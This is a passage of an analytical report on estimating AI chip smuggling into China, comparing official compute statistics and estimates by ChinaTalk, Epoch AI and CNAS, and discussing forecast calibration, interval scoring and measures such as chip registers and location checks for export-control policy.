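The 1,590 is almost certainly a 16-bit figure. If it were an 8-bit figure, it would be worth only about 795 in 16-bit arithmetic, and China's capacity would have fallen by a quarter between September and December 2025. The last column below is based on an H100 performing about 990 trillion 16-bit calculations per second, or 0.00099 exaflops.

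| Date | Official capacity (exaflops) | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 million |
| September 2025 | About 1,054 | 1.1 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million |

The official figures describe capacity inside China, so we should compare them with ChinaTalk's total without rented compute, 1.8 million H100e. The official figure for March 2026, a few days before ChinaTalk published, is 1.9 million. This match is more meaningful than the one between ChinaTalk's own two estimates, because the conversion had no adjustable percentage and the government didn't get its number by counting Nvidia's sales.

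But the two agree much less closely for earlier dates. By June 2025 China had received almost all of its legal imports. If we add what Huawei, other Chinese chipmakers and smugglers had probably supplied by then, ChinaTalk's method would give roughly 1.3 million H100e, compared with an official 0.8 million. The official total then rose by 1.1 million in nine months, which is faster than estimates of production and smuggling can easily explain. Data centres may have taken months to install chips they had bought earlier, or officials may have begun to include facilities they had previously missed. The growth from March to September 2026 is easier to explain. It is equivalent to about 0.7 million H100s, and Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's 2026 output and of smuggling at the 2025 rate add up to 0.68 million over half a year.

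It is also unclear what the official totals cover. Owners of smuggled chips may not report them, which would make the total too low. Without smuggled chips, ChinaTalk's figure would be 1.4 million, a worse match. The total could also be too high. Tao writes that Beijing has encouraged local governments to build computing centres ahead of demand, and officials who want to look successful may report capacity that isn't running yet.

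IDC's figures are somewhat lower than the government's. Tao cites an IDC projection of 1,037 exaflops for the end of 2025. A later report by IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur, summarised by Global Times, projects 2,576.5 exaflops for 2026, 87.9% more than in 2025. That implies about 1,371 exaflops for 2025, equivalent to 1.4 million H100s. Together, the official and commercial figures make it unlikely that ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China is wrong by more than a factor of about 1.5. None of them covers compute rented abroad, which is the most uncertain component.

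### The comparison with the Top500

Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry and information technology, announced the March total on 21 April 2026, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The South China Morning Post then reported that the total was more than 6,000 times China's computing power on the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The Star reprinted the report as *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a headline that suggests China had been hiding nearly all of its compute.

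The article itself says the two figures are not directly comparable. The Top500 measures 64-bit calculations, which scientific simulations need, while the official total counts the much easier 16-bit ones. The article estimates that the 1,882 exaflops would be only 120 to 230 exaflops by the Top500's standard.

That would still be about 400 to 700 times the Chinese total on the list, which was roughly 0.3 exaflops. The rest of the gap comes from what each figure covers. The Top500 lists only supercomputers whose owners submit results, and China has stopped submitting its most advanced machines. The official total covers AI data centres across the country, most of which would never have been submitted to a list of scientific computers. The United States has a similar gap. Its companies' AI chips come to roughly 14 million H100e, or 14,000 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, which is almost 8,000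 times the speed of El Capitan, its fastest machine on the list.

The ratio can also change greatly when China's AI compute barely changes. Shenzhen Government Online's *Guangdong-developed LineShine tops latest TOP500 supercomputer ranking* (2026) reports that LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer, entered the list in first place in June 2026 with 2.198 exaflops. With that machine included, the official AI total for June was less than 1,000 times the Chinese total on the list.

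## Testing calibration when the true number is unknown

People who give 90% intervals usually make them too narrow. In the late 1960s Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard students for 98% intervals for quantities such as the number of cars the United States imported in a year. *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982) reports that 426 of 1,000 true values fell outside the intervals, when only about 20 should have.

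Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004) that people's intervals miss the truth too often mainly because they are consistently too narrow. Some were only 40% as wide as they needed to be. On a bell curve, a 90% interval that narrow contains the truth only 49% of the time. Erratic widths were a smaller problem, though they would cause too many misses even if the average width were about right.

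That is close to what other researchers find. In a 2008 paper subtitled *What Does Expertise Buy You?*, Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Ilan Yaniv reported that 90% intervals typically contain the true value about 50% of the time. They asked IT professionals and university students about both the IT industry and the students' university, so that each group was expert in one subject. The experts' guesses were closer to the truth, but their intervals were also narrower, so they missed the true value about as often as novices did.

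Forecasting in one's own job doesn't seem to help much either. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey collected more than 13,300 stock market forecasts from American financial executives over ten years. The executives' 80% intervals contained the actual return only 36% of the time, according to *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013). (The sample is less impressive than it sounds, because everyone who answered in a given quarter was forecasting the same return.)

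A Monte Carlo simulation doesn't remove this problem, because researchers choose the ranges that go into it. If every input range in a product is only 40% as wide as it should be on a log scale, the product's range will be too narrow by the same proportion. Correcting Epoch AI's interval for smuggling through 2025 this way would widen it from 290,000–1.6 million H100e to about 78,000–5.6 million. The bottom of that range is hard to believe, since the known cases alone come to about 151,000 H100e after discounts for doubtful allegations. Known cases limit how wrong a smuggling estimate can be, so Epoch AI is probably less overconfident than someone answering trivia questions.

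### What training and better questions achieve

Alpert and Raiffa showed later groups of students how badly they had done and then asked them more questions. The share of true values outside the 98% intervals fell from 34% to 19%, still almost ten times the intended 2%.

Weather forecasters do much better. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler asked forecasters for 75% intervals for the next day's temperatures, and about three-quarters of the intervals contained the true value. But forecasters find out every day whether they were right, which people who estimate smuggling may never do.

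Changing the question is easier than training analysts. Soll and Klayman got wider intervals when they asked for the low end and the high end separately instead of asking for a range. Anders Winman, Patrik Hansson and Peter Juslin reported an even larger effect in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004). Their participants were overconfident when they produced their own intervals, but the overconfidence almost vanished when they judged how likely a ready-made interval was to contain the answer. So one simple test of a smuggling estimate is to show other analysts the interval without its stated confidence level and ask how likely it is to contain the true number.

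### The forecasts of 2023

An old forecast can reveal overconfidence if enough has been learned since. In October 2023, CNAS forecast 12,500 chips for a concerted smuggling effort. Its later median estimate for 2024 was 140,000, about 11 times as many.

The figure of 12,500 doesn't appear in the text of CNAS's 2023 paper and presumably comes from the simulation behind it. The paper says that a concerted effort could bring in "anywhere from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips per year". That range includes 140,000, but it would include almost any other plausible number too.

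A longer study from the same month is easier to test because it gives numbers. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) forecast smuggling in 2025, assuming that smugglers linked to China aimed for large quantities and faced no new countermeasures.

| Forecast for 2025 | Median (chips) | 95% interval | Chance of more than 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many shell companies placing small orders | 1,500 | 10 to 190,000 | 13% |
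| A few cloud companies placing bulk orders | 14,000 | 900 to 210,000 | 33% |
| Overall view | 5,500 | 150 to 200,000 | About 20% |

Later median estimates for 2025 are 216,000 chips (ChinaTalk) and 280,000 (Epoch AI), both just above the top of the overall forecast's interval. If we treat that forecast as log-normal, it implied about a 2% chance of a number as high as either estimate.

The interval may still have contained the true number, because the later figures are also estimates and both could be too high. ChinaTalk's interval for 2025 starts at 123,000 chips and Epoch AI's starts at 110,000, both well inside the range from 2023. Grunewald also worked on the CNAS model that both later estimates build on, so the comparison partly shows one researcher changing his mind.

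The evidence against the 2023 median is much stronger. At the price per chip in Epoch AI's case list, the $510 million of Supermicro servers that allegedly reached China in the spring of 2025 would be about 16,000 chips, or three times the median forecast for the whole year. The median was therefore very probably too low, but the true number may still lie within the forecast's wide interval.

The median was too low whether or not the forecast's stated conditions were met. By "China-linked actors", Grunewald and Aird meant people with connections to the Chinese state, including those it merely tolerates. It is debatable whether independent dealers in Shenzhen qualify. But Grunewald and Aird expected less smuggling without a concerted effort, so if the condition failed, their unconditional forecast would have been even further off.

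Grunewald and Aird's largest error concerned the shell companies. Their median for that pathway was 1,500 chips in 2025, while the newer CNAS model has a median of about 118,000 for the corresponding dealer pathway in 2024, almost 80 times as many. The median for the cloud pathway rose only from 14,000 to about 63,000. Grunewald and Aird also lowered their overall median because they had a general sense that large-scale smuggling is "harder in practice than it seems from afar".

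They mention one other estimate from 2023, by a researcher named Pollack, of about 50 A100s diverted to China a year, with a 95% interval of 0 to 40,000. That also looks too low, but the two forecasts shouldn't count as separate failures, because both were published when the press had found only small deals, and Grunewald and Aird knew Pollack's work.

Their guess for 2023 was in the hundreds, with a 95% interval of 25 to 5,000. *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls*, a CNAS commentary from June 2023, mentions reporting that 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips were already in China. This doesn't contradict the guess, because Chinese companies had legally bought nearly 200,000 A100s before the ban, and those chips counted as restricted afterwards.

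One forecast in the 2023 study seems to have come true. Grunewald and Aird gave about a 70% chance that, if smuggling passed 25,000 chips a year, the Bureau of Industry and Security would suspect large-scale smuggling within a year. All the later median estimates put smuggling above that level in 2024, and US authorities began investigating Megaspeed the same year. Yes-or-no forecasts like this are easier to check than estimates of quantities, and estimators could publish more of them.

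### Comparing the tails of two estimates

Two estimates of the same quantity can be checked against each other even if nobody knows the true value. For 2025, ChinaTalk's median is 312,000 H100e and Epoch AI's is 480,000. In the table, both distributions are treated as log-normal, and the possible outcomes are divided at the ends of ChinaTalk's interval.

| Compute smuggled in 2025 | ChinaTalk's probability | Epoch AI's probability |
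|---|---|---|
| Below 176,000 H100e | 5% | 4% |
| 176,000 to 565,000 | 90% | 57% |
| Above 565,000 | 5% | 39% |

The medians differ by a factor of only 1.5, but Epoch AI considers a total above 565,000 H100e about eight times as likely as ChinaTalk does. They disagree even more about totals above 1.29 million H100e, which have a 5% chance according to Epoch AI and about a 1 in 30,000 chance under ChinaTalk's distribution.

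ChinaTalk and Epoch AI disagree this much despite using largely the same news reports and the same indictment, so at least one of them has probably misjudged the upper tail. Two calibrated estimators can disagree this much if they have different information. For example, a forecaster who has seen the radar and one who hasn't will give different chances of rain, and both may be right as often as they claim.

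If we trust the two estimates equally, ChinaTalk's 90% interval has about a 73% chance of containing the truth, the average of its own 90% and the 57% that Epoch AI's distribution puts inside it. Epoch AI's 90% interval has a 91% chance, because ChinaTalk's distribution puts 92% of its probability inside that interval.

Part of the disagreement is about which chips smugglers brought in, not how many. When the estimates are compared by number of chips, the probability Epoch AI gives to a total above ChinaTalk's upper end drops from 39% to 29%. Comparing the two estimates also can't reveal an error they share. Both may be too low if SemiAnalysis's much higher figure from November 2026 is right.

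Readers can also compare an estimator's stated confidence with its published interval. ChinaTalk says it is confident that its national total is right within an order of magnitude and "would be shocked" if it were accurate far beyond that. Taken literally, this allows anything from 280,000 to 28 million H100e. Even a narrower reading, a factor of about three either way, allows 890,000 to 8.9 million. The published 90% interval is 1.8 to 4.8 million, less than a factor of two either way. The statement may just be modesty, but if it describes what ChinaTalk believes, the interval is far too narrow.

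### How much an estimate should move

ChinaTalk raised its estimate from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro indictment. That revision doesn't by itself show poor calibration, since estimators should revise their figures when they get new evidence.

Calibration does restrict the direction of revisions. If estimators could predict that the next news would raise their estimate, they should raise it now. So the average of all the possible revised estimates, weighted by their probabilities, should equal the current estimate. (This holds exactly for the mean of the distribution and only roughly for the median.)

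It also restricts their size. News that moves an estimate a lot should usually leave the estimator less uncertain. If the distributions are log-normal, σ₀ is the width before the news, σ₁ is the expected width afterwards, and r is the typical size of the revision on the log scale, then

r = √(σ₀² − σ₁²)

ChinaTalk's current interval gives a σ₁ of 0.35, and the revision was ln(312/240), or 0.26. A revision of that size would be typical if σ₀ were about 0.44, which corresponds to an earlier interval of roughly 116,000 to 496,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's article doesn't give the earlier interval, but if that interval was about as wide as the current one in relative terms, the model did not allow for the discovery of a scheme as large as Supermicro's.

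One revision is too little to show a bias, but estimates for 2025 have risen several times. A 2023 forecast put the number at 5,500 chips, and later estimates were 216,000 and 280,000. Soon after ChinaTalk's revision, Epoch AI published a still higher estimate of 480,000 H100e. Estimators seem to start too low and catch up slowly.

However, readers could see mostly upward revisions even if the estimator were perfectly calibrated, because discoveries make news and small downward revisions rarely do. Suppose there is a 10% chance each quarter that a huge new case will raise the estimate by 30%. A calibrated estimator should then lower the estimate by about 3% in each quarter without one, because the absence of new cases is weak evidence that fewer exist.

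To tell the two explanations apart, we would need estimators to update on a fixed schedule. If ChinaTalk reran its model every quarter and the result kept rising without even a small decline, that would be good evidence that its estimates are too low.

### Practising on numbers that become public

Estimators can also test themselves on the kind of question the classical model uses, such as what Nvidia's sales will be next quarter. Surprisingly few questions are needed to detect serious overconfidence, but detecting a mild case takes many.

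Suppose an estimator gives ten 90% intervals and fails the test if fewer than seven contain the truth. A calibrated estimator would fail about 1% of the time, while one whose intervals contain the truth half the time would fail 83% of the time. It would take around a hundred questions to distinguish an 80% hit rate from a 90% one about as reliably.

The questions also have to be reasonably independent. Ten intervals for different Nvidia products in one quarter are closer to one test than to ten, because a surprise in total revenue would affect most of them.

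Evidence about Megaspeed's inventory and from Yih-Shyan Liaw's trial may soon make it possible to check two of the input ranges in Epoch AI's model. If the trial showed that only $800 million of Supermicro servers had reached China, the true figure would be below Epoch AI's range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. That would suggest that the researchers had read the indictment too confidently, which would be a reason to question their other ranges too.

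### Scoring an interval

The interval score, which Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery discuss in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2007), combines accuracy and width in a single number. For a 90% interval from L to U and a true value x, the version on the log scale is

score = ln(U/L) + penalty

where the penalty is 20 × ln(L/x) if x is below L, 20 × ln(x/U) if x is above U, and zero if x is inside the interval. Lower scores are better.

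Because of the factor of 20, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the interval they actually believe. Raising the upper end slightly adds the same amount to the width whatever the true number is, but reduces the penalty for missing by 20 times that amount if the true number is higher. Raising the upper end therefore improves the expected score until there is only a 1 in 20 chance that the true number lies above it, which is where the upper end of a 90% interval should be.

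ChinaTalk's interval for 2025 has a width of ln(565/176), or 1.17, and Epoch AI's has a width of ln(1,289/189), or 1.92. If the true value were 350,000 H100e, both intervals would contain it and each score would equal the interval's width, so ChinaTalk would have the better score. If the true value were 700,000, ChinaTalk's score would include a penalty of 20 × ln(700/565), or 4.28, while Epoch AI's would include none.

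| Assumption | ChinaTalk's score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| The true value is 350,000 H100e | 1.17 | 1.92 |
| The true value is 700,000 H100e | 5.45 | 1.92 |
| Average score if ChinaTalk's distribution is right | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Average score if Epoch AI's distribution is right | 4.6 | 2.4 |

ChinaTalk's interval would score better than Epoch AI's for any true value below about 587,000 H100e, which has a probability of about 63% even under Epoch AI's own distribution. But ChinaTalk's losses at higher values would be so much larger that Epoch AI's interval is usually the safer choice. Based on the last two rows, ChinaTalk's interval would have the better expected score only if we were more than about 75% sure that its distribution was right rather than Epoch AI's.

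Even if the total turned out to be 350,000, that wouldn't show that ChinaTalk was calibrated, because an overconfident estimator does well on many estimates and very badly on a few.

### Hidden stocks that someone later counted

During the Second World War, Allied analysts wanted to know how many tanks Germany was making. Ordinary intelligence relied on sources such as prisoners and agents. A group of economists instead used the serial numbers on captured equipment. If serial numbers run from 1 to N without gaps, and the highest of k captured numbers is m, a good estimate is

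N = m + m/k − 1

The gap above the highest captured number should be about as large as the average gap below it. With five captured tanks and a highest number of 60, the estimate is 60 + 60/5 − 1, or 71 tanks. The economists also had to work out how German factories assigned numbers to gearboxes, chassis and other parts.

After the war, investigators obtained the German production records. Richard Ruggles and Henry Brodie published the comparison in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (1947).

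| Month | Estimate from serial numbers | Ordinary intelligence | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The serial number estimates were off by 39% in the first month and by 10% or less in the other two. Ordinary intelligence estimates were 4.5 to 8 times the true number, and more reports from the same kinds of sources would probably not have fixed that.

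The formula wouldn't work directly on smuggled chips because Nvidia's serial numbers cover chips sold to all its customers, while the serial numbers used in the original estimate covered only German tanks. Even if Nvidia numbered its chips consecutively, we would use the highest number found in Shanghai to estimate the company's worldwide production. To count smuggled chips, investigators would need to know who was supposed to own each one.

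US intelligence agencies made a much worse mistake about Soviet missiles during the Cold War. In early 1960 they projected that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. By September 1961, satellites had photographed many of the possible missile sites, and the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25, when the actual number was about four.

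The 1960 projection had an interval ratio of only 1.4, and even its lower end was about 35 times too high. The September 1961 range was much closer but still missed. Analysts had based their estimates partly on how many missiles the Soviet Union could have built, and Grunewald and Aird later reasoned similarly from how many chips smugglers could bring in. The missile estimates were too high and the chip estimate was too low, so this kind of reasoning doesn't seem to produce a consistent bias that estimators could correct for.

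Hidden stocks can also turn out larger than expected. In 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, said that the Soviet nuclear arsenal had peaked at 45,000 warheads in 1986, about 12,000 more than Western analysts had believed.

### Measures that would reveal the number

The most direct way to count smuggled chips would be to keep a register of who owns every exported chip and inspect some of them at random. CNAS proposed this in 2023. Owners would mail selected chips to a US government office at short notice, and officials would check the serial numbers and look for tampering. If S is the number of chips on the register, the number of inspections needed to have probability p of finding at least one missing chip when N are missing is

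n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

A 90% chance of detecting 10,000 missing chips out of 1 million requires 229 inspections. CNAS estimated that 500 inspections would cost about $11 million a year, mostly for permanent staff.

CNAS designed the programme to detect large-scale smuggling, but the same inspections could also measure it. Suppose the register lists 3 million chips and 466,000 of them, Epoch AI's median for 2024 and 2025 combined, are in China. A random sample of 229 chips would include about 36 that their owners couldn't produce. From that sample alone, investigators could estimate that 466,000 chips were missing, with a 90% interval of about 350,000 to 580,000. The interval ratio would be 1.7, compared with 5.1 for Epoch AI's estimate in chips.

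This is much better than anything researchers can do with press reports, but the register would have to include chips sold before it began, and the owners of those chips are not required to keep records for it. Some missing chips would also turn out to be broken, lost or in countries other than China.

A weaker version would require owners to report transfers. In 2025 CNAS published draft wording for such a rule. Anyone who moved or sold more than 100 controlled items abroad within three months would have to give the Bureau of Industry and Security the items' serial numbers and the new owner's name and address. CNAS thinks the Bureau could adopt this rule under its existing powers. A smuggler could lie in the report, but investigators who later found the chips in China would know whose report was false. Smugglers could also stay below the threshold of 100 by splitting their orders among shell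 companies.

Chips could also prove their own location, for example through the time a signal takes to travel. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and the reply time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres. This could confirm that a chip is near Kuala Lumpur, but it would have trouble distinguishing Hong Kong from Shenzhen.

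A chip that doesn't reply might be in China, switched off or broken. Among the chips covered by the checks, the number that don't reply would therefore be an upper limit on the number smuggled. Older chips are harder to check because smugglers have no reason to install the necessary software. A missing reply from an older chip would still be some evidence of smuggling if most legitimate owners did install it.

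The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department authority to verify where exported chips are and who owns them. On 26 March 2026 the bill was cleared for a vote of the full House, though Kozlowskyj (2026), in *AI Chip Smuggling*, writes that Congress "approved" it that day. It still had to pass both chambers, and Kozlowskyj expected chip companies to resist it because of the cost. CNAS argues that the Bureau could make periodic location checks a condition of export licences without waiting for such a law.

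The whistleblower rewards that senators proposed in an April 2025 bill would probably raise the share of schemes that are detected. Estimators would have more confirmed chips, but they still wouldn't know that share, so they might be no better at guessing how many chips remained hidden.

None of these measures would count the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. A rule making cloud companies identify their customers would help, but ChinaTalk was still asking the government for one in April 2026. Licence applications under the November 2026 rules should show the government how much capacity Chinese companies want, but outside researchers will benefit only if the government publishes the totals.

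## What a wide range can and cannot settle

Claims about the scale of chip smuggling into China have differed by far more than a factor of five, so ChinaTalk is too pessimistic when it writes that, without a concrete figure for China's compute, judgements about the success of export controls "can only be based on hunches". In 2023 one researcher put smuggling at about 50 A100s a year. Jensen Huang has insisted that Nvidia's most advanced servers are too big to smuggle, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*, although Taiwanese prosecutors have since charged people with getting 74 AI servers into China. At the other extreme, one reading of SemiAnalysis's estimate from November 2026 implies 3.75 million H100e.

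Epoch AI's interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e through 2025 is wide, but it is incompatible with the two low views. It also makes the high one unlikely, even after allowing for ten more months of smuggling.

### Testing a claim against a threshold

To see whether a range answers a question, we can state the value at which the answer would change and then find the probability on each side of it. For a log-normal estimate with median m, the probability that the true value exceeds a threshold t is

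P(total > t) = Φ(ln(m/t) / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. For example, did smugglers bring in more compute than the 460,000 H100e that China imported legally, by ChinaTalk's count? Epoch AI's median is 660,000 and σ is 0.52, so ln(660/460)/0.52 is about 0.70, and the probability is 76%.

The last column of the table doubles σ, because people's intervals are usually too narrow.

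| Claim about smuggling through 2025 | Threshold (H100e) | Probability | Probability with σ doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was more than negligible | 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 97% |
| It exceeded legal imports | 460,000 | 76% | 64% |
| It exceeded China's own production | 904,000 | 27% | 38% |
| It exceeded a million | 1 million | 21% | 34% |
| It exceeded legal imports and domestic production combined | 1.36 million | 8% | 24% |

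Doubling σ moves every probability towards 50% but never past it, because the median stays the same. The least likely claim changes most in relative terms, from 8% to 24%. Overconfidence is therefore most worrying for decisions that depend on an unlikely outcome.

The claim that smuggling is negligible fails with either σ. What counts as negligible is a judgement, but 100,000 H100e would be about 7% of what China imported legally or made itself. The known cases alone come to about 151,000 H100e, so we can reject the claim without relying on the tail of a bell curve.

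The comparison with legal imports is much less secure. Allowing for the uncertainty in legal imports lowers the probability only from 76% to 75%, but with ChinaTalk's own smuggling estimate it is 49%. The choice of unit can matter more than narrowing the smuggling range. If we count an H20 as equal to an H100, as we might for inference, legal imports rise to 1.7 million and the probability falls to about 3%.

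Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* cites Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips make up around a third of China's compute, and possibly most of it. That is accurate, but the probability that they make up most of it is only about 8% (last row of the table).

Some claims hold across a whole range, so we can accept them without knowing where in the range the true value lies. For example, even ChinaTalk's upper estimate of all the compute China can use, 4.8 million H100e, is less than a quarter of the world total.

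This conclusion still depends on the range used for each component. Replacing ChinaTalk's upper end for smuggling with 3.75 million would raise the total to 7.2 million, or 36% of the world's compute. Using King's ceiling of 9 million for rented compute would raise it to 12 million, or 60%, but only if Chinese customers had rented every available chip. "Less than half" is therefore a much safer claim than "less than a quarter".

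### How much information a range adds

Suppose that someone who had read nothing about smuggling gave a 90% interval of 1,000 to 10 million H100e. The log standard deviation of that interval is 2.80, compared with 0.52 for Epoch AI's. The information gained from the narrowing, in bits, is

log₂(σ before / σ after) = log₂(2.80 / 0.52) ≈ 2.4

Each bit of information halves the width of the interval on the log scale. Narrowing Epoch AI's interval until its ends differed by a factor of two would take another 1.3 bits, so its researchers already have about two-thirds of the information needed to get from near ignorance to that estimate.

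The full gain is real only if the interval is calibrated. If Epoch AI's interval were 40% as wide as it should be, like some that Soll and Klayman studied, the true gain would be 1.1 bits and the rest would be false precision.

Even a much wider range can exclude a lot. Erich Grunewald forecast that smugglers would bring 20,000 B300-equivalents into China in 2026, with a fiftyfold range of 2,000 to 100,000. The B300 is a later version of the B200 with about the same 8-bit speed, so his forecast is equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100e, with a range of 5,000 to 250,000.

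Epoch AI's median for 2025 is 480,000 H100e, almost double the top of Grunewald's range. His forecast therefore gave only about a 1% to 3% chance that smugglers would match that figure in 2026. It also implied that smuggling would be a minor source of chips. He expected China to acquire 320,000 B300-equivalents from all sources, so even 100,000 smuggled ones would be less than a third of the total. But the range left open whether smuggling would almost stop or continue at half the 2025 rate, the most important question for judging a year of enforcement.

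The forecast's range may also have been too narrow. Grunewald expected legally imported H200s to supply about 60% of the total, or around 480,000 chips. In November, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimated that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China. Companies that can't get H200s legally have more reason to buy smuggled chips, so the true figure for 2026 could well be near or above the top of his range.

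### When a narrower range is worth paying for

Better information helps a decision-maker only if it could change a choice. Its value is the expected result of choosing after learning it, minus the expected result of choosing now.

CNAS recommends that Congress raise the Bureau of Industry and Security's budget by $122 million, from $191 million to $313 million. Suppose that the extra money would stop a fifth of all smuggling and do nothing else, and that the government puts a fixed value on keeping one H100e out of China. These assumptions are invented, but they let us calculate how much smuggling there must be for the spending to break even. The probabilities are based on Epoch AI's estimate for 2025.

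| Value of keeping out one H100e | Break-even smuggling per year | Chance that smuggling exceeds it | Value of knowing the exact amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 122,000 H100e | 99% | About $200,000 a year |
| $1,000 | 610,000 H100e | 34% | About $23 million a year |

At $5,000 per H100e, Congress should approve the spending for almost any value in the range, so a perfect count would be worth very little. At $1,000, the spending would lose about $8 million a year on average and Congress should refuse it, but that would be the wrong decision if smuggling turned out to be high. A perfect count would therefore be worth about $23 million a year at $1,000 per H100e, more than the $11 million cost of CNAS's proposed programme of 500 random inspections.

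The assumption that enforcement would stop a fifth of smuggling affects the result just as much. If enforcement would stop only a fiftieth, the break-even point at $5,000 per H100e would rise from 122,000 to 1.22 million, and the spending would probably not be worthwhile. Nobody has published good evidence on this effect, so studying what past enforcement achieved might help Congress more than another estimate of the total.

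We can apply the same test to the chips that were missing at Megaspeed. Nvidia now says it has identified "substantially" all of them, but Grunewald notes that it hasn't said how many it found. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. If Megaspeed diverted nothing, Epoch AI's method would give a combined median of roughly 560,000 H100e, and the probability that smuggling exceeded legal imports would fall from 76% to about 65%. If all 50,000 missing chips went to China, that probability would rise to about 84%. The difference would change the decision of someone who needs to be 80% sure, but not of someone who acts on whatever is more likely than not.

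A newer report by The Information could matter more. It alleges that a network of companies moved around 240,000 chips, mostly H100s and H200s, into China. If the report is right, and if the chips arrived by the end of 2025 and none belong to known cases, then smugglers brought in at least about 390,000 H100e. Ruling out all lower totals would raise the 76% probability to about 90%, but the probability of more than a million H100e would rise only from 21% to 25%. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* says Reuters could not verify the report, and Grunewald says it is unclear how much of the total overlaps with Megaspeed's purchases.

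By contrast, the October 2026 charges against Greg Lui, a computer supplier, concern servers worth more than $300 million. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, those servers would add about 17,000 H100e, less than 3% of Epoch AI's median. The case matters for enforcement, but it has almost no bearing on any of these thresholds.

### Objections to publishing such estimates

Epoch AI's interval is wide, but evidence could still refute it. A register with random inspections could show a total of 200,000 or 2 million H100e, and either would be outside the interval. It is more fair to object that nobody could refute CNAS's 2023 range of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year. A single number would be harder to test fairly than a range, because it would almost certainly be wrong and would not indicate how large an error to expect.

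Another objection is that readers will drop the range and quote the median as fact. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, did roughly this when it endorsed the Chip Security Act, writing that "an estimated 140,000 advanced chips", worth $5 billion to $7 billion, reached China in 2024. Under CNAS's distribution, the true number has only about an 18% chance of being within 25% of 140,000. At the same prices per chip, the CNAS interval would run from about $0.7 billion to about $40 billion.

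Leaving out the range was misleading, but it doesn't necessarily undermine the argument for the bill. If location checks are as cheap as supporters believe, they may be worth requiring even if smugglers brought in only 20,000 chips. The omission would matter more if the case for the bill depended on the $5 billion figure.

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, raises a deeper objection. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), he criticises analysts who present exact findings that depend on assumptions they can't support. One of his examples is also about smuggling. In the 1990s, two American research organisations reached opposite conclusions about whether the government should spend more on intercepting cocaine or on treating users. A National Research Council committee that Manski chaired found that neither study was a sound basis for policy.

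Epoch AI publishes its assumptions and a wide interval, so it avoids the worst of this. But a figure such as 76% still looks like a measurement, even though it depends heavily on a guess about the detection rate. One remedy is to apply the threshold test to that guess. With 151,000 H100e in known cases, total smuggled compute exceeds legal imports if investigators and reporters have detected less than 33% of smuggling, and it exceeds a million H100e if they have detected less than 15%. Readers can judge those rates without accepting Epoch AI's distribution. The study of corporate fraud that helped shape Epoch AI's guess found a detection rate of about a third, and at that rate smuggled compute would nearly equal legal imports.

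Manski prefers to start with what the data show under very weak assumptions and then add stronger ones, so that readers can stop where they no longer agree.

| Assumption added | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| The quantity in the Hao Global plea deal is correct | At least 1,776 |
| The other known cases are about as reliable as Epoch AI thinks | At least about 151,000 |
| The detection rate is between 10% and 80% | 189,000 to 1.5 million |
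| The resale estimate is largely independent evidence | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The claim that smuggling is more than negligible depends only on the first two assumptions, while any claim about a million H100e depends on the third.

Some critics would give only bounds. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* cites a Bloomberg report that US officials think smugglers have brought in at least 115,000 chips. A lower bound like this is easier to defend than Epoch AI's median, but Congress can't use it to determine whether smuggling is above or below 610,000 H100e a year.

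Bounds don't remove the need for judgement either. Without probabilities, Manski suggests rules such as minimax regret, which chooses the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. If the budget example uses $1,000 per H100e and treats Epoch AI's 2025 interval of 189,000 to 1.29 million as firm bounds, approving the money could waste up to $84 million a year, while refusing it could forgo up to $136 million. Minimax regret therefore favours approval, whereas calculating with probabilities narrowly favoured refusal. Using bounds avoids guessing which values are likely, but the decision then depends entirely on the ends of the range, which are usually the least certain part.

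### What the figures imply for export controls

Analysts draw different conclusions from similar numbers. In 2025 CNAS wrote that smuggling was probably large enough to "significantly" undermine the American effort to limit China's access to advanced AI. In 2026 Grunewald wrote that smuggling does not make the controls ineffective. King also thinks the controls on chip sales appear to be working overall.

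CNAS reached its verdict without estimating a very large share of smuggled chips. If its distribution is right, they made up about 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%, and about 6% of the inference compute. CNAS also rejects the view that the controls have failed. It quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on chip shipments were.

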